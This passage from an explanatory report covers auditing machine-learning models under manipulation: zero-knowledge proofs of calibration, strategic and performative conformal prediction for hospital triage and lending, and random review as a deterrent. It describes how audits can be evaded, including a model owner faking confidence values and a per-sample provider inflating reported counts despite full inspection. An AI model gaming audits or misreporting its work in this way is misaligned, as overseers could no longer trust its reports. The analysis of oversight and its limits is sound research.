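where $t$ is a publicly known tolerance. If the model reports about 60 percent confidence on a bin of cases and gets 94 percent of them right, the difference is 34 percentage points. In the loan test, the difference in the affected bin was about 11 points.

The model's owner might invent better confidence values for the audit or refuse to reveal the model. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without disclosing the data behind it, addresses both problems. The owner first commits to one model and can't swap it during the audit. The proof then shows that this model produced the confidence values for the reference cases and that every bin is within the tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

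The audit can miss the manipulation if the reference set contains few people from the affected group. A model can also fail the audit because it is poorly calibrated by accident, so failing does not prove bad intent. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, but an estimated 333 seconds for an image model. Checking 1,000 reference cases would take nearly four days for the image model, and presumably much longer for a large language model.

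A provider that charges per sample has an incentive to inflate the number of samples it reports, and *Strategic Self-Consistency* shows that the provider can do so even when an auditor inspects the whole sequence of answers.

### Calibrating a threshold when people adapt to it

A conformal threshold can become outdated because the hospital starts using it. If patients learn which descriptions lead to quick acceptance, their notes will change, and the old calibration cases will no longer resemble the new ones. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) seeks guarantees for this situation. It assumes that people can alter their inputs in response to the threshold but that the correct answer stays the same, as when a patient exaggerates without becoming sicker.

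Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, also allow the outcome to change, as when a loan affects whether the borrower can repay other debts. They ask for a guarantee that holds once the rule and people's behaviour have settled. They measure responsiveness by $L$, the most the distribution of cases can move, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the rule. In their lending example, $L$ is high if a loan strongly affects repayment or if many applicants are close to the cut-off, and low if altering an application is expensive.

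If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the error limit for every such population and still give informative answers. With two triage labels, the only safe choice may be to return both labels for every patient, which sends everyone to a doctor. If $L$ is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}.$$

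That means about four times as much data at $L=0.5$, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9.

The hospital should therefore wait for people's behaviour to settle before it calibrates. If its rule is still a distance $\varepsilon$ from the settled one, calibrating on fresh cases can leave the error rate up to $L\varepsilon$ above the limit. With $L=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is up to 3.5 percentage points. To estimate $L$, the hospital would have to change its rule and observe how the cases change.

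### What an opponent can break, and what random review still guarantees

| Approach | What an opponent can break | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vote test | The link between the model's favoured answer and the right one, or the independence of the samples if the opponent supplies them | A valid certificate for the note as written, if the samples are genuine |
| Cost threshold | The estimated chance that an answer is right, and the cost of a review if the queue is full | A sound way to choose once the hospital has new estimates |
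| Conformal threshold | Exchangeability between past and new cases | The error limit plus the size of the shift, which the hospital usually doesn't know |

Random review of accepted answers does not depend on any of these assumptions. If the hospital picks the cases at random after accepting the answers, nobody can write a note that avoids selection. The results give a valid upper limit on the error rate among the answers accepted in that period, whether the errors came from the model or from manipulation. The hospital must reserve time for these reviews so that they still happen when many other cases need review.

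The reviewer also needs evidence that the submitter does not control. A doctor who only rereads a false note may approve the same wrong answer, but one who examines the patient can discover the error. In Berg and colleagues' study, loan officers manipulated applications even though the bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans. The researchers think many of the changes were too subtle to detect.

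Random review can discourage people who submit often. If doctors review a tenth of accepted answers and recognise every error, someone with ten false acceptances has a 65 percent chance that at least one will come to light, and someone with 30 has a 96 percent chance. For a single attempt, suppose a false acceptance is worth $g$ to the submitter and discovery cancels the gain and adds a penalty $F$. If the hospital reviews a share $a$ of accepted answers, cheating has a negative expected value only when

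$$F > \frac{1-a}{a}\,g.$$

If a tenth of answers are reviewed, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain to deter manipulation. A hospital can hardly punish a frightened patient that severely, but it could end its contract with a clinic that repeatedly falsifies notes.

Random checks can still miss rare manipulation. If one in 200 accepted answers is false because someone altered the note, a random check of 100 accepted answers has a 61 percent chance of finding none of them.
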